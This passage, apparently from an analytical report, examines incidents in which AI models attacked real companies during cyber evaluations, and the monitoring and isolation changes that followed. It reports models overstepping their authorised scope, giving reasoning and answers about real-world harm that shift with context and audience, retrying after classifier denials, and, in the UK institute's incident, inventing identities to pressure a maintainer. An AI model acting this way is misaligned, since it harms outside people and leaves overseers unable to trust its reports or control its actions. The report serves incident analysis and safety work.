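| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target that access was not permitted | Engagement fell to 23%, nearly all of it reading rather than changing anything |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | It stopped completely |
| Research model, after losing its target | Permission to end an impossible task without penalty | It gave up within four turns every time |

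Opus 4.7 had already recognised that it was attacking a real company, so more evidence of that made no difference. It had assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and a clear statement about authorisation stopped it. This could not have been learned from the original transcript alone, because the model hardly considered the question there.

Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one more turn since the reminder, and in 40% after three turns. Without a reminder it never stopped. These re-runs began when the model was well into its attack, so they don't show that an instruction at the start of a run is useless. Anthropic thinks a prompt with a clear scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. But a team shouldn't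 rely on one sentence to keep a model in scope for 30 hours. The framework can enforce the scope or repeat it.

Re-running also made the one apparently good outcome less reassuring. In July, Anthropic had found it encouraging that the research model recognised a real company and stopped. When investigators restarted that model from the same point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions depend heavily on one another, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is more accurate.

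Edited transcripts and made-up tool results may make a model behave differently than it would in a real run. Earlier misconduct in the transcript may also encourage the model to keep misbehaving. Comparing versions of the same transcript is therefore more informative than any single percentage.

A security team could use the same method after its own incident if it had kept the full text. It would also need access to the same version of the model, which may be a problem if the provider has withdrawn it.

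### Why Anthropic withdrew its July account

In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It based this on the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet simulated. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their own statements. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they were reckless in pursuing the task.

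The case against the July account is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided it was probably in a simulation and went ahead.

Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. Part of this gap may be justified, since the copies hadn't read the prompt that ruled out internet access. The comparison shows that the model could recognise the evidence, but it doesn't show how much weight the model should have given to the prompt.

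The answers Mythos 5 gave when questioned at different points in the transcript are harder to dismiss. Soon after it committed to its plan, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250 the share had dropped to about 15%, although the model had seen more of the real internet by then. The share was near zero when the model published the package around action 1,400, then rose to about 40% after the framework condensed the conversation to save space. The model's answers evidently depended on something other than the evidence it had seen.

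Its answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question was described as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it reverted to complete certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

None of this proves that the model was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Tools that examine a model's internal activity found weak signs of unstated doubts, but those tools can produce false explanations. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

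An auditor doesn't have to settle that question. Written reasoning is worth keeping because it can show which risks a model considered, but it isn't a reliable record of why the model acted. The auditor can treat it like a statement from someone involved in an incident and compare it with the agent's actions and the evidence the agent had.

Questioning an agent afterwards has similar limits. Opus 4.7 answered yes in 75% of samples when asked whether it was authorised to access the real company's system. When asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted. The second question was better because answering it required a fact that somebody could check.

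A day after publishing the September assessment, Anthropic corrected two details. PyPI had removed the package in under an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the research model had broken into one neighbouring system, not several.

### Would an automatic check have stopped the attacks?

Complete transcripts were kept, but they didn't prevent any harm while the agents were working because nobody was reading them at the time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

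Mythos 5 decided to publish the package by about action 70 of 1,881 and succeeded around action 1,400, after long attempts to get an email address and a phone number. If the actions were evenly spread over a run of at least ten hours, a supervisor would have had about seven hours to stop it, far longer than with a single destructive command that takes effect in a second.

Anthropic tested whether the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have stopped the first three incidents. A check of this kind outperformed human testers in Anthropic's approval experiment. If the classifier denies an action, the agent gets the reason and may try something else. After three denials in a row, the system asks the user.

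The last column of the table is a rough calculation. It assumes that every action had the same independent chance of denial.

| Incident | Actions the classifier would have denied | What the model did after a denial | Average number of actions before three denials in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried a similar action, which the classifier denied again | 7 |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Generally left the real target alone | 11 |
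| Research model | 7% | Rarely continued the attack | 3,100 |

For Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, the system would probably have requested a person's decision very early. For the research model, the average wait for such a request is more than twice the length of the entire run of about 1,330 actions. Real denials probably come in clusters, which would shorten the wait, but a person might still never have heard about the attack. Even when the system requests a decision, someone has to be available to answer, and approval fatigue could lead that person to let the agent continue.

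The percentages are not the chances of preventing harm, because one denial at the right moment can end an attack, while a model that keeps trying may get past a classifier that denies most of its actions. Anthropic did only a limited number of re-runs to see what happens after a denial. It expects that the check would have been broadly successful against Mythos 5 and would have prevented harm in the Opus 4.7 incident, but might not have prevented harm with the research model.

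Anthropic attributes the 7% to the run's resemblance to an ordinary exercise and to the classifier's instructions not to block intended capture-the-flag activity. Any automatic check on a penetration test has this problem unless it is given the systems in scope, and none of the prompts specified them. The stricter filters in Anthropic's products would have blocked all three runs, but they would also have blocked the exercise, because they react to instructions to attack a target.

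A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it.

Cutting the test environments off from the internet, as intended, would have been simpler and more effective than any of these controls. Anthropic believes it would have prevented the incidents. Someone could have checked the isolation by testing the connection before the run, without having to judge the agents' intentions.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

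The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed a similar incident much sooner. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July 2026. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the Mythos 5 figures. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, so there was no hidden connection to discover. Its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The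 incident therefore lasted days rather than months, although a monitor built for the evaluation could have caught it earlier. Separate agents also helped one another, which didn't happen in Anthropic's incidents. One left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and reused its accounts. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated repeats of the incident and found that the model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

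### What has changed since

Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task seems wise, given how often Mythos 5 tried again after a denial. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the incidents, but it built them after studying those incidents, so they may be less reliable against new kinds of escape.

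Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now use a test environment that has no internet access by default, and must verify this before every evaluation. The prompt must state what is in scope and phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that may turn out to be false. A monitor that knows the scope must watch the run and end it if the agent goes outside that scope.

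Testers should also confirm beforehand that the exercise can be solved, because agents with an impossible task tend to look outside the exercise. That check would not have helped in two of the four incidents, because the research model's target shut down partway through the run and the Opus 4.6 agent disabled its own target. Judging by the re-runs and the eight failed attempts to stop, a reliable way to give up would have been more useful in both, but the rules Anthropic published in August don't include one.

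Newer models still need this supervision. In a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the model running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic now includes such scenarios in its pre-release tests.

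AISI made similar changes. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that, by the time it was able to resume most evaluations on 1 October, the institute had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and revised the design of its evaluations. AISI argues in the same paper that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. It has also released Transect, an open-source tool that it says helps evaluators decide which parts of an agent's work to examine and check their interpretation against the transcript.

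Most of what is known about Anthropic's incidents still comes from Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that Irregular was conducting its own investigation. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can examine that case. It has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. It initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. AISI planned a separate METR review of its own incident. As of early December 2026, METR doesn't appear to have published findings from either investigation.
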